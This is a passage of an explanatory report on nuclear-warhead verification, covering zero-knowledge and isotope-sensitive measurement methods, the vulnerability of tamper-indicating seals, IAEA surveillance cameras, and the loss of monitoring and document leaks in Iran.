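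The researchers also tested the method, using 5-centimetre cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead, seven bubble detectors and an agreed total of about 1,200 bubbles. The genuine arrangement passed. They easily detected a mirror-image arrangement, an added steel cube and a missing one. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect, because a genuine item would give a result that far off by chance about once in 77 tries. They counted the bubbles with a commercial reader and its software, and checked the results by eye on large prints. The reader brought electronics back into the process, but only after the preload had hidden the secret.

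When a test succeeds, the detectors hold no secrets, so the host can let the inspector take them home. The host cannot do this with an information barrier that has measured a real warhead. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by a panel at Sandia (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues), lists the inspector's ability to keep the detectors among the method's strengths. The panel also praised letting the inspector choose the detectors at the last minute, which could be useful with other kinds of equipment.

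Their main objection concerns tests that fail. If the neutron source produced 10% too few neutrons, the pixel with a secret count of 1,800 would finish at 4,820, while one with a secret count of 4,000 would finish at 4,600. The shortfall grows with the secret count, so the detectors together would show a faint picture of the warhead. If the source never came on, they would show the entire preload. A slight misalignment would reveal edges, and errors too small to notice in one inspection could add up over many. The panel suggested mixing up the detectors before counting the bubbles, so that nobody knew where each had been, but it was not sure that even this would hide everything.

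The zero-knowledge method thus gives the host the strongest guarantee when everything works but a weak one when something breaks. Information barriers like AVNG protect the host better in a failure, because they shut down and erase their memory when a fault or intrusion occurs. Like the template method, the zero-knowledge method also depends on a genuine reference. Marleau and colleagues pointed out that it needs the reference warhead itself at every inspection, kept under unbroken guard, whereas a template machine needs only a stored measurement.

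### Encryption by a metal foil

Fast-neutron measurements do not reliably distinguish some materials, so a carefully chosen substitute might pass. In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016) proposed a method that responds to individual isotopes. According to MIT News, they simulated its use on a Soviet warhead from the 1989 Black Sea experiments. Kemp called it "the first unspoofable warhead verification system for disarmament treaties" in a tweet quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*.

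The method sends a beam of high-energy photons through the warhead. Each isotope absorbs photons at its own particular energies, so the beam comes out with gaps that depend on what was inside. The beam then hits a metal foil containing the same isotopes, which absorb photons at those energies and emit them again. Lead shields the detectors from the warhead, so they record the foil's glow. In simplified form, the height A of one isotope's peak is

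A = C × e^(−μD) × f(X)

where C depends on the beam and detectors, μ is how strongly the isotope absorbs, D is how much of it the warhead contains, and f(X) depends on how much the foil contains. The host keeps X secret, so the inspector cannot work out D from A. But if two warheads produce the same peaks with the same foil, they probably contain the same material. The spectrum acts as a physical hash, a scrambled fingerprint that is useful only for comparison.

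Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, tested the technique on plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic. In the fakes, lead replaced some or all of the uranium. They scored each object by dividing its difference from its template by the uncertainty, and raised an alarm above 3. The three all-lead fakes scored 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7, and one with half its uranium replaced scored 4.6. A genuine object measured again on another day scored 1.7, mostly because the beam had drifted. The fakes changed only the material, so these tests do not establish that the system is unspoofable. Vavrek and colleagues listed fakes with the right material in the wrong shape as future work.

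Real warheads are much thicker than the test plates. Vavrek and colleagues estimated that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could check one of their modelled uranium designs in 15 to 20 minutes per angle, while the hardest plutonium design would take about five hours. That seems manageable for a treaty covering a few hundred warheads a year.

They also acknowledged that the method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the scrambled spectrum. One isotope can produce several peaks, and each gives the inspector another equation. With enough equations, she might be able to solve for D. To prevent this, the host can put extra plates of warhead material in the beam without revealing their thickness. The inspector could then calculate at most an upper limit. Vavrek and colleagues said that a vital next step was to study fully what else the spectrum might reveal.

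*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed that a similar approach works with neutrons. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a system that uses electronics again, but for a much simpler task. The system selects certain isotope resonances, blocks the rest of the signal and produces simple on-off pulses, so it never records a full spectrum. The paper claims that this removes the burden of authenticating digital hardware at every stage of the process. Someone would still have to check that the circuit selects the agreed resonances and blocks the others, but that is a much smaller job than authenticating a computer.

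*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes "warhead passports", encrypted records that follow each warhead through its life. A state could prove that every change in its records obeyed the treaty without revealing the records. Perry's colleagues demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. The proofs depend on each state's own inventory database, which Perry argues is hard to falsify because a state that loses track of its warheads endangers itself. That argument is reasonable for the main database, but a state could still produce a valid proof from a false entry. Inspectors would therefore need a detector to check some of the entries against real warheads.

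## Seals and how often they have been defeated

Inspectors cannot remeasure every warhead or fuel container on each visit, so they want to be able to tell whether anyone has opened an item since they last checked it. Warhead detectors depend on this too, because MacArthur and colleagues' spare machines, a stored template and Glaser's reference warhead all have to stay unchanged between inspections. A seal is the cheapest way to check that they have.

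### What a seal can show

*Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) defines defeating a seal as opening and reclosing it, or replacing it with a counterfeit, without the inspector finding out. Anyone with wire cutters can remove most seals, but a visibly cut seal has still served its purpose, which is to reveal tampering.

Whether a seal works depends partly on the person who inspects it. Johnston, who led the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos, thought that defeating a seal, unlike breaking into a safe, is mostly a matter of fooling people. He argued that a seal is no better than the way people buy, store, install, inspect and dispose of it.

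An intact seal also cannot show whether someone drilled through the side of the container, as Smartt and Gastelum (2015) pointed out in *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey*. Designers therefore make the container itself show damage. Anodised aluminium, for example, has an oxide surface that looks different from the metal underneath, so a cut should be visible. But containers in a working plant also get scratched and dented through normal use, so an inspector has to decide which marks suggest tampering.

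### The IAEA's seals

IAEA inspectors put seals on nuclear material, on plant equipment that should not move, and on the agency's own cameras and instruments. The IAEA reported verifying 27,900 seals in 2021 and about 26,000 in 2023. It verified more than 24,000 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Recent figures for each type of seal are hard to find, but over 17,000 of the seals verified in 2021 were passive, meaning they need no power, according to the IAEA's *Small device big effect*. Most of the rest were presumably electronic, and inspectors may have checked some of them more than once.

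The most common type of seal has long been the metal cap seal, a coin-sized device of copper and brass that dates from the 1960s. The inspector threads a wire around the item and through the seal, then snaps the cap onto the base. Each seal has unique markings inside, made with scratches and solder, and the IAEA photographs them before sending the seal out. On a later visit, the inspector checks the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff open it and compare the markings with the photographs.

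The materials for a seal cost perhaps a dollar, but checking the seals takes the work of about two staff, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Heidi Smartt of Sandia told the magazine that checking for tampering was "relatively subjective", because staff have to handle the seal and judge whether anything about it worries them. The method is also slow, so an inspector who removes a suspect seal may have left the country before anyone confirms the tampering.

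The COBRA seal uses a loop of optical fibre and costs about $100. The inspector photographs the seal's unique pattern after installation and compares that photograph with a new one on each visit, so the seal can stay in place. One version also has particles of hematite, an iron mineral, in its body, and drilling into the body would disturb their arrangement. About 1,000 COBRA seals were in the field in 2014, when the IAEA was using about 20,000 metal seals a year, according to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*.

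Electronic seals, which can cost a few thousand dollars each, monitor a loop continuously and record when it opens. The IAEA's long-serving model, the Electronic Optical Sealing System, also has optical fibres in the walls of its case, so cutting into the case interrupts the light. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the model's successor, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, was in use at eight facilities in four countries by mid-2025. It also gives the reliability of the agency's electronic seals and other monitoring systems as more than 99.9%. That figure measures how rarely the equipment breaks down, so a seal that someone had defeated without being detected would count as working.

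The field-verifiable passive seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, is gradually replacing the metal cap seal. Each seal has a unique pattern etched into its surface. When attaching it, the inspector takes three photographs with a special reader, and the IAEA receives copies. On a later visit the inspector takes new photographs, and the reader's software helps compare them with the originals. The seal needs no battery and can be attached without tools.

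Checking the seal during the inspection gives a faster answer, but the inspector has to do it in the host's building, with a reader that must be carried and protected. The decisive examination of the metal seal happened in Vienna, out of the host's reach. Sending the photographs to headquarters keeps some of that advantage.

### The Los Alamos studies

Johnston's team spent more than a decade trying to defeat seals. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* (Johnston, Garcia and Grace, 1995) reports a quick, low-technology way to defeat each of the 79 designs examined, some of which were in use or under consideration for nonproliferation and weapons control.

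Johnston and Garcia described the next sample, of 94 designs, in more detail in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*. It contained 28 adhesive tapes, 18 metal cables, 13 plastic seals, 10 metal ribbons, 10 bolts and smaller numbers of other types. The team devised and demonstrated one to three defeats for each design, counting a defeat only if the usual inspection procedure for that seal would miss it. The attackers could use cheap, publicly available tools, a machine shop, and any information the manufacturer or user would give to anyone who asked. They defeated all 94 designs, one in three seconds and another in just over two hours.

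*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) covered 198 seals and 289 attacks, and again every seal was defeated. The published abstract calls these 198 seals "additional", but they probably include the earlier 94, since adding the two figures gives 292, more than the 244 that Johnston reported four years later.

The 244 designs included mechanical and electronic seals from government and industry, and the most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. The results were similar to those for the 94, although the attacks were faster on average:

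| | 94 seals | 244 seals |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 132 | 393 |
| Mean time per attack | 4.3 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Mean cost of tools and supplies | $56 | $78 |
| Correlation between a seal's price and attack time | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The shorter time does not mean that seals were getting worse, because Johnston counted only the time spent at the container for the 244 seals, whereas the earlier figure covered completing the attack. A few slow and expensive attacks raise the averages. The medians for the 244 were 43 seconds per attack, $5 for tools and supplies, and 9 cents to repeat the attack on another seal. The median time to think of a successful attack was 12 minutes.

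Price was a very poor guide to security. Its correlation with attack time was 0.10, so differences in price accounted for about 1% of the variation. On average, each extra dollar spent on a seal added about a quarter of a second to the attack time. More advanced technology helped only slightly more, with a correlation of 0.19. In *Nuclear safeguards and security* (2005), Johnston, Warner and colleagues wrote that electronic seals were often easier to defeat than cheap mechanical ones.

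About 19% of the 244 designs, or roughly 46, had some role in nuclear safeguards. The summary does not name them or give their results separately, so it does not show how quickly the IAEA's own seals failed. But according to the 2005 paper, the team had defeated at least 20 seals then in nuclear use somewhere in the world.

### Seals on warheads

Johnston presented the figures for the 244 seals to a joint US–Russian working group on tamper-indicating devices in Moscow in September 2006. Both countries had reason to be interested, because inspectors who measure a warhead once and seal its container can follow it through storage and dismantlement without measuring it again at every step. Avoiding those measurements also reduces the risk that a detector will reveal the warhead's design.

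*Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* (Johnston, 2001) found that few seals seemed to have been designed with disarmament in mind. Most were designed for an easier problem, such as protecting a company's warehouse from a few thieves when the company owns the building and chooses the staff. In treaty monitoring, the suspected cheat owns the building and is a state with national laboratories (Johnston et al., 2005).

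The inspector may not be allowed to touch the container, in which case the host's staff attach or remove the seal while the inspector watches. Most designers assume that whoever installs the seal is honest, but the staff could leave it not quite closed or switch it for another by sleight of hand. Johnston and colleagues recommended challenge inspections and letting the inspector keep the used parts of the seal.

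A conventional seal has to preserve the evidence of an intrusion until the inspector returns, which gives the intruder time to hide that evidence or make a fresh copy of the seal. A proposed alternative, the "anti-evidence" seal, starts with a secret that only the inspector knows and erases it as soon as someone opens the container. The intruder cannot restore the secret, and even a perfect copy of the hardware is useless without it.

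Their prototype, the Time Trap, contained less than $8 of parts. When someone opens the container, the seal displays the time and a code that is valid only for that minute, then erases the codes for all later times. If the host opens the container on Monday, the seal cannot produce the right code when the inspector opens it on Friday. An inspector who reports the correct code to headquarters also shows that she looked at the seal. By 2006 the team had more than 20 such designs, some purely mechanical.

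The idea is sound, but it depends on the seal erasing its secret before anyone can read it, and a state could assign a whole laboratory to defeating that step. The Time Trap also has a programmable processor, which a host would have to certify before allowing it inside a container with a warhead. The seal's inventors were the people who had defeated the other seals, so a different team should try to defeat this one, but neither the 2005 paper nor the Moscow talk describes such a test. Johnston himself told the working group that any security device has unlimited vulnerabilities, most of which nobody will ever discover.

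### Laboratory defeats and real inspections

A practised attacker at a workbench has advantages that an intruder in a storage vault lacks. Johnston and Garcia acknowledged that some of their methods for defeating seals needed considerable practice or the manual skill of an average artisan, though many did not. They also wrote that their work, like any vulnerability assessment, had serious limitations.

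The practice and time needed to defeat a seal are a weak defence against a state, however. A host can train a technician for months, and if inspectors are away for just as long, it makes little difference whether the work at the container takes 43 seconds or two hours. The host's access to spare seals matters more. A commercial seal is easy to buy and practise on, whereas the IAEA controls its own stock and records each seal's markings before use. A host may still be able to examine the seals on its premises, but it risks damaging one that the inspector expects to find intact.

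Johnston and Garcia counted an attack as successful if the normal inspection procedure would not detect it, but their paper does not describe giving real inspectors a mixture of opened and untouched seals to sort. The defeats therefore show that the seals were vulnerable, but not how often inspectors would have been fooled. The sample also included only two passive fibre-optic seals and three electronic ones, so it provides little evidence about the IAEA's more advanced types.

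Repetition also helps the inspector. Suppose a state has to open ten containers to get the material it wants, and each resealing has a 10% chance of being noticed. If each attempt carries a separate risk of a mistake, the inspector has about a 65% chance of noticing at least one resealing. If the inspector cannot detect the method at all, repeating it adds no risk for the state.

These results are limited evidence about safeguards as a whole, because the IAEA does not rely on seals alone. If someone opens a container without disturbing the seal, a camera may still record it, or inspectors may find less uranium than the state declared. In June 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that the first goal of any visit to Iran would be to check whether seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors,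 IAEA chief says*). Inspectors need both checks, because someone may have taken material without breaking the seal, and a broken seal does not show what was taken.

A second safeguard adds less protection if the same person can defeat both. The IAEA protects its cameras with seals, so a host able to open and close those seals might also reach the cameras. If inspectors doubt a seal on fuel, they can remeasure the fuel, but they cannot easily remeasure a warhead. A warhead treaty would therefore have to rely more on its seals than the IAEA does.

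### What changed afterwards

The Los Alamos team thought that many seals needed only small, cheap improvements to the device or how people used it. It expected a large gain just from teaching security staff which attacks were most likely and having them look for signs of those attacks. Johnston added that people learn this best by seeing examples. But the 2002 study found that users almost never made such improvements.

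The IAEA has since designed a new passive seal. According to *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021), the agency had to balance security against cost and ease of use, and the seal had to be acceptable for joint use with other inspectorates. Instead of sealing every cask, the agency now monitors some storage sites with a laser curtain that detects anyone entering the area. By the end of 2024, it had installed these curtains at five facilities in four countries.

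Sandia has built a prototype passive seal that makes the inspector's judgement easier. Damage lets in oxygen, which irreversibly turns the material inside dark brown, and the change is usually visible within a day. The seal also contains a random swirl of coloured beads that would be hard to copy. The design addresses the subjective examination that Smartt criticised, though the IAEA is not a customer.

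Rules for using seals can also help. By 2017 the IAEA let plant operators either attach or remove some seals, but not both, according to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*. An operator who attached a seal badly would therefore have to expect an inspector to remove it. The rule becomes expensive at sites like Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel, where staff will have to attach and remove seals almost every day for decades.

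There is less evidence that training has changed. The IAEA's 2025 account of its workforce mentions 47 different staff courses but does not say whether any teach inspectors to recognise a defeated seal.

There also seems to be no recent public survey comparable to Johnston's, so the best-known defeat rates describe seals that were on the market two decades ago. Newer designs may be much better, but attackers also have better tools. Smartt and Gastelum warned in 2015 that newly available technologies could help adversaries attack both seals and enclosures, leaving inspectors at a disadvantage. The IAEA has a good reason not to publish the weaknesses of seals in use, but as a result outsiders have descriptions of the new features and no figures on how well they resist attack.

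## IAEA cameras, remote data transmission and Iran's accusations

The IAEA also relies on cameras, because a broken seal does not show who broke it or what they took. It had 1,133 cameras in place in 2009, according to its *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011). Fournier (2016), in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*, put the number at more than 1,400. That count is ten years old, so it is only a rough guide to today's total.

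The cameras are meant to preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that an item or site has not changed between inspections. The IAEA has lost that continuity twice in Iran, for centrifuges after February 2021 and for enriched uranium after June 2025, and neither loss required forged images.

### From the lens to the analyst

The IAEA's "next generation" surveillance system takes still pictures, which use less battery power than film and are easier to review. According to Fournier, the interval between pictures can be anything from one second to ten minutes or more. The camera would miss a job that was started and finished between two pictures. Enrichment plants need short intervals, but longer ones are enough in a storage hall, because moving a heavy container takes a crane, and installing a crane takes long enough to appear in the pictures.

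The sensor, the main electronics and the cryptographic keys sit in a secure core inside a sealed housing. Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012), a training presentation, describes a housing that destroys the keys when someone tampers with it. If an intruder opens the camera to feed it false pictures, the camera can therefore no longer sign anything. The housing doesn't stop anyone from smashing the camera or covering the lens.

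The camera signs each picture before the picture leaves the core. It reduces the image to a short string of data that would change if any part of the image changed, then signs that string with a private key that only this camera holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The IAEA vouches for which public key belongs to which camera. Without that step, a host could build its own camera with its own key and sign false pictures.

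An old picture still has a valid signature, so the host could try to resend last month's images. Signing the time along with each image guards against this, and the IAEA's handbook lists time stamping among its data security requirements.

After signing the picture, the camera encrypts it so that outsiders cannot read it. This protects the host, because a picture of a plant floor may show commercial secrets and the handbook notes that safeguards data often travel over unsecured lines. But the host cannot read the encrypted pictures either, so it has to rely on the inspector's account of what they contain.

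The camera stores the encrypted picture on an internal memory card. Equipment in a sealed rack nearby keeps further copies on a second card and a pair of mirrored 128-gigabyte drives. If each picture took up one megabyte, each drive would hold almost two and a half years of one camera's pictures at ten-minute intervals, but only a day and a half at one per second. Someone therefore has to collect the data or replace the storage from time to time.

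Some systems also send their data to the IAEA as they record it, so inspectors need to visit less often. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved routine remote transmission at light-water reactors in the United Arab Emirates. A host that controls the line can't read or alter the pictures without the keys, but it can cut the line. The only copies are then those in the camera and the rack, and an inspector has to collect them in person.

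At the receiving end, software decrypts the pictures, checks the signatures and picks out those that show movement. An inspector then compares them with what the operator declared. If the operator reported moving one container on Tuesday and the pictures show two, the inspector can ask about the discrepancy. The software reduces the number of pictures to review, but a person still has to recognise that something in them is odd.

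### What a signature cannot prove

Sandia's presentation asked trainees to "think like a bad-guy" and work out how to defeat a camera, giving a spoofed image as an example. If the camera signs each image as it takes it, spoofing the image afterwards is very hard, and it is easier to fake the scene in front of the camera. A signature proves that a particular camera took a picture, but it would be just as valid on a picture of an empty container that looks full, or of a photograph held in front of the lens.

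The best safeguard against a deceived camera is a second instrument that measures something else. Fournier describes a neutron detector that the IAEA mounts on containers of spent fuel while they travel to storage. It can run on battery power for up to eight weeks. An empty container might look normal on camera but would not produce the expected neutron reading. The host could hide a neutron source inside, much as the Russian team at Sarov imitated plutonium with californium, but it would then have to keep the false camera and neutron records consistent for the whole journey.

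The protection also weakens when the lens and sensor are outside the core. In places with very high radiation, the IAEA uses analogue camera heads, which send an ordinary video signal down a cable to the secure electronics. The electronics can sign only the signal that arrives, so someone who cuts into the cable and plays in a recording will get a valid signature on it.

*Use of Specialized Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data* (Simlinger, Rocchi and Hadfi, 2014) described two remedies that the IAEA was testing. One is a commercial chip that monitors a cable for changes in its wiring, which would be cheaper than enclosing the cable in a specially made tamper-indicating conduit. The other uses the faint noise pattern that every image sensor leaves in its pictures. The pattern differs between sensors, so it can be used to identify which sensor took a picture.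 Preliminary tests were promising, but they used pictures from the IAEA's own digital cameras. Someone with enough pictures from a sensor could also measure its pattern and try to add it to a forgery.

A simpler weakness is that the cameras need power. The cameras and their racks have backup batteries, and the cameras report on their own condition, so the IAEA should notice when one has a problem. But if the electricity stays off long enough, the cameras stop recording. The gap looks the same whether the host cut the power or a storm did, and in both cases the inspectors have to measure the material again.

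### Equipment shared with the operator

Nuclear plants have their own cameras and instruments, and sometimes there is no room for a second set. Simlinger and colleagues mention cases in which the IAEA has to share an analogue signal with a camera built into the facility. The operator then worries that the agency's equipment will interfere with running the plant or collect more than it should, while the agency worries that the operator will change the signal before the agency receives it.

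Both sides are safest if the signal splits as close to the sensor as possible. One branch goes to the operator, who uses it as before. The other goes straight into the inspector's electronics, which sign and encrypt it. If the inspector's branch can only receive, a fault in it can't disturb the plant. The operator can still tamper with anything upstream of the split, so a cable monitor would be useful there.

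The newer cameras are easier to share. Each can provide up to four channels, encrypted with separate certificates, so in principle two organisations could use the same camera without seeing each other's pictures. Each camera also has three levels of access, the lowest of which gives a user only encrypted data. A computer in the plant could therefore store pictures and pass them on without being able to decrypt them.

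Operators also handle some of the IAEA's seals, and Fournier reports that inspectors compare an electronic seal's record with the operator's declaration. These seals can trigger a camera to take a picture when they are opened.

But the host still supplies the building, lighting and main electricity, and controls who enters. Iran's case showed how much monitoring depends on the host.

### The cameras at Karaj

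The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. It also gave the IAEA a monitoring scheme of seals, cameras, sensors and daily inspections, which CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) calls the most intrusive on the planet. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. Iran followed the rules on access until mid-2019, then began to break the deal's limits.

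In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the nuclear deal's extra monitoring. The IAEA's cameras kept running under a temporary arrangement, but Iran held the recordings and said it would hand them over only if the sanctions were lifted. The agency therefore could not view the recordings, even though the cameras worked and nobody could forge the images.

Some of the cameras were in a workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, that made parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. On 23 June 2021 someone attacked the workshop. Iran blamed Israel, which did not claim responsibility. Iran then took down the agency's four cameras. When Iran let inspectors see them in early September, the inspectors found one destroyed, with its storage medium missing, and another badly damaged.

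The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, went to Tehran and agreed a compromise on 12 September. Inspectors could service the equipment and replace its storage media, but the used media would stay in Iran under both parties' seals. The next day he said the cameras would be repaired "in the coming days", according to Iran International's *Director General of the Agency* (2021). He also told the IAEA's Board of Governors that his confidence in being able to maintain continuity of knowledge had "significantly further declined", according to the conflict-research group Crisis Group.

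The deal immediately led Western governments to drop a planned resolution against Iran, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*, published that November. Inspectors serviced the equipment at other sites, but later in September Iran refused to let them into Karaj, saying that the site was under investigation and had never been part of the agreement.

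Iranian officials said they were investigating whether the saboteurs had used the IAEA's cameras. Grossi rejected the idea. On 15 December Iran agreed to new cameras at Karaj, and two days later Grossi put one on a table at a press conference in Vienna to show reporters how it was sealed. He also said it was strange that the storage medium had disappeared. Within weeks Iran had moved the work from Karaj to Isfahan.

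### What is known and what is alleged

The damage, the missing storage medium and the refusal of access are documented, but what happened to the storage medium is not. The blast may have destroyed it, or Iran may have kept it because of what it had recorded. In the second case, signing and encryption would have prevented Iran from handing over a doctored version, so it could only hand over the real recording or withhold it.

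Little evidence supports the claim that the cameras helped whoever attacked Karaj. The attackers might have obtained pictures, but no recordings had left Iran since February, so any pictures would have been at least four months old and would have come from the IAEA's files, not from the cameras. The cameras might also have contained a hidden transmitter, like the antennas that American technicians reportedly built into the UN's relay stations in Iraq. That precedent makes the suspicion reasonable, but Iran held all four cameras for months and never published evidence of a transmitter. The attackers could also have used satellites or people on the ground.

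Iran had a fair claim to examine the equipment. In the December agreement, the IAEA offered Iranian officials a sample camera to analyse with inspectors present. But Iran could learn little about the installed cameras from a sample the IAEA had chosen. MacArthur and colleagues' lottery would suit this case better, because Iran would pick some cameras at random to take apart and the IAEA would install the rest. Neither side is known to have proposed it.

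The dispute soon mattered less, because Iran took down cameras elsewhere without citing sabotage. In June 2022, after the IAEA's Board censured it for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 of the cameras installed under the 2015 deal. About 40 others stayed in place, since Iran's basic safeguards agreement required monitoring with or without the deal. The agency later put some cameras back, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran* reported, but this could not fill the months-long gap in the surveillance record.

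The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) states that the agency has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021. The agency therefore does not know how many centrifuges Iran has or whether Iran is making more. If inspectors returned, they could count the centrifuges Iran showed them, but they would have no independent figure to check that count against.

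### After the attacks of June 2025

Inspectors could still visit the declared plants, however, and measure the enriched uranium there. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% used in weapons. The agency had verified all but eight kilograms of this.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections, with Iran's agreement, and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. The agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that on the first day of the bombing Iran's foreign minister announced "special measures" to protect nuclear equipment and material. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of material.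 On 2 July an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency.

An agreement signed in Cairo that September was meant to restore inspections. Iran declared it void on 20 November, the day the Board asked in a resolution for a full account of the uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

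The agency now watches most of the programme through commercial satellite images. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. A camera inside the tunnel could have shown what the vehicles carried, which a satellite can't, if someone could collect its pictures. Grossi said in June that there was a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

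In its latest report, sent to member states on 13 November 2026, the IAEA says it cannot conclude that Iran has not diverted nuclear material. The agency's own standard is to check highly enriched uranium every month, but it had not done so for 17 months. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the bombing started. In the last quarter they inspected only the Bushehr power reactor, which was undamaged.

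After such a gap, uranium is easier to account for than centrifuge production. The agency has a good figure for the stockpile from before the attacks, so inspectors who regained access could weigh what they found and compare the two amounts. If some uranium were missing, though, they could not tell from the measurement when it was removed or where it went. Some of the stockpile may also be buried under rubble.

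Each side blames the other for the loss. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that at the Board's meeting on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. He has a point about the uranium, since inspections stopped because of the bombing. But Iran has kept most of its sites closed since then, and it withheld the centrifuge recordings four years before the bombing began.

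Iran's fear of what inspections might reveal is also more than a pretext. Iran told the agency this month that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under American threats to attack its nuclear sites, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*. Even a perfectly secure camera would not remove that fear, because it has to show the IAEA where the uranium is, which someone planning an air strike would also want to know.

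The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and scientists, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Iran objected to the reward in a letter to the IAEA and asked it to make sure that nobody disclosed or misused the agency's information about the nuclear programme.

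## Leaks of confidential information held by the IAEA

The IAEA has to decrypt a camera's pictures to use them, so even well-encrypted pictures can leak from its computers, its staff or the governments it reports to. Iran accuses the agency of passing Iranian secrets to Iran's enemies. There is much better evidence for the agency's accusation that Iran obtained confidential agency documents, but nobody has explained publicly how the documents got out.

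### What the agency holds and must protect

The IAEA holds a state's declarations of material, the designs of its nuclear facilities, and the measurements and pictures taken by IAEA inspectors. The agency also writes documents that the state is not supposed to see, such as inspection plans, lists of questions and assessments of the state's answers.

The IAEA's file on Iran is large. In 2024 the agency carried out 493 inspections there and checked facility designs 144 times. Iran quoted these figures from the agency's annual safeguards report in a letter that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

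Governments other than the one being inspected supply some of the IAEA's information. In 2008 Olli Heinonen, then the agency's head of safeguards, revealed that several countries' intelligence agencies had provided evidence about Iranian weapons research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran papers imply atomic subterfuge*. A leak of such material could expose a government's spies as well as the inspected state's secrets.

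The IAEA's model safeguards agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, requires the agency to "take every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. The agency may not publish what it learns or pass it to any state, organisation or person. The main exception is that it may give its Board of Governors, and staff who need it for their work, as much specific information as safeguards require. Because 35 governments sit on the Board, the agency can obey this rule and still show information about an inspected state to that state's rivals.

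A state can reduce the risk of leaks by keeping sensitive documents on its own territory. US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules let American companies ask that such information not be physically sent to the IAEA. Under an older version of the rule, if the NRC agreed, the documents stayed at a set location where inspectors could read them. The inspectors still learned what was in them, but anyone who broke into the IAEA's computers would find only the inspectors' notes.

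### The agency documents in Iranian hands

On 31 May 2025 Grossi sent the Board an assessment of Iran's past nuclear work (GOV/2025/25). The assessment cited "conclusive evidence" that Iran had "actively collected and analysed" highly confidential agency documents, according to *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. Grossi warned that this could undermine the agency's work in Iran.

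Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) write in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the confidential IAEA documents Iran obtained included questions inspectors intended to ask in upcoming inspections. They also note that the IAEA's report did not discuss how Iran got the documents.

On 9 June Grossi told reporters that the matter "dates to a few years ago". When one asked whether the documents were originally Iranian papers that Israel had seized and given to the agency, he said no and mentioned documents from member states and the agency's own assessments. If he was describing what Iran had obtained, information from other governments had leaked too.

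Iran had replied on 3 June. It called the passage "slanderous", complained that the agency had presented no proof and demanded that it withdraw the accusation. In its reply, Iran did not say whether its officials had ever held such documents. The agency had indeed published no proof, but publishing the documents would have disclosed what it was trying to protect, and explaining how it knew about them might have exposed a source.

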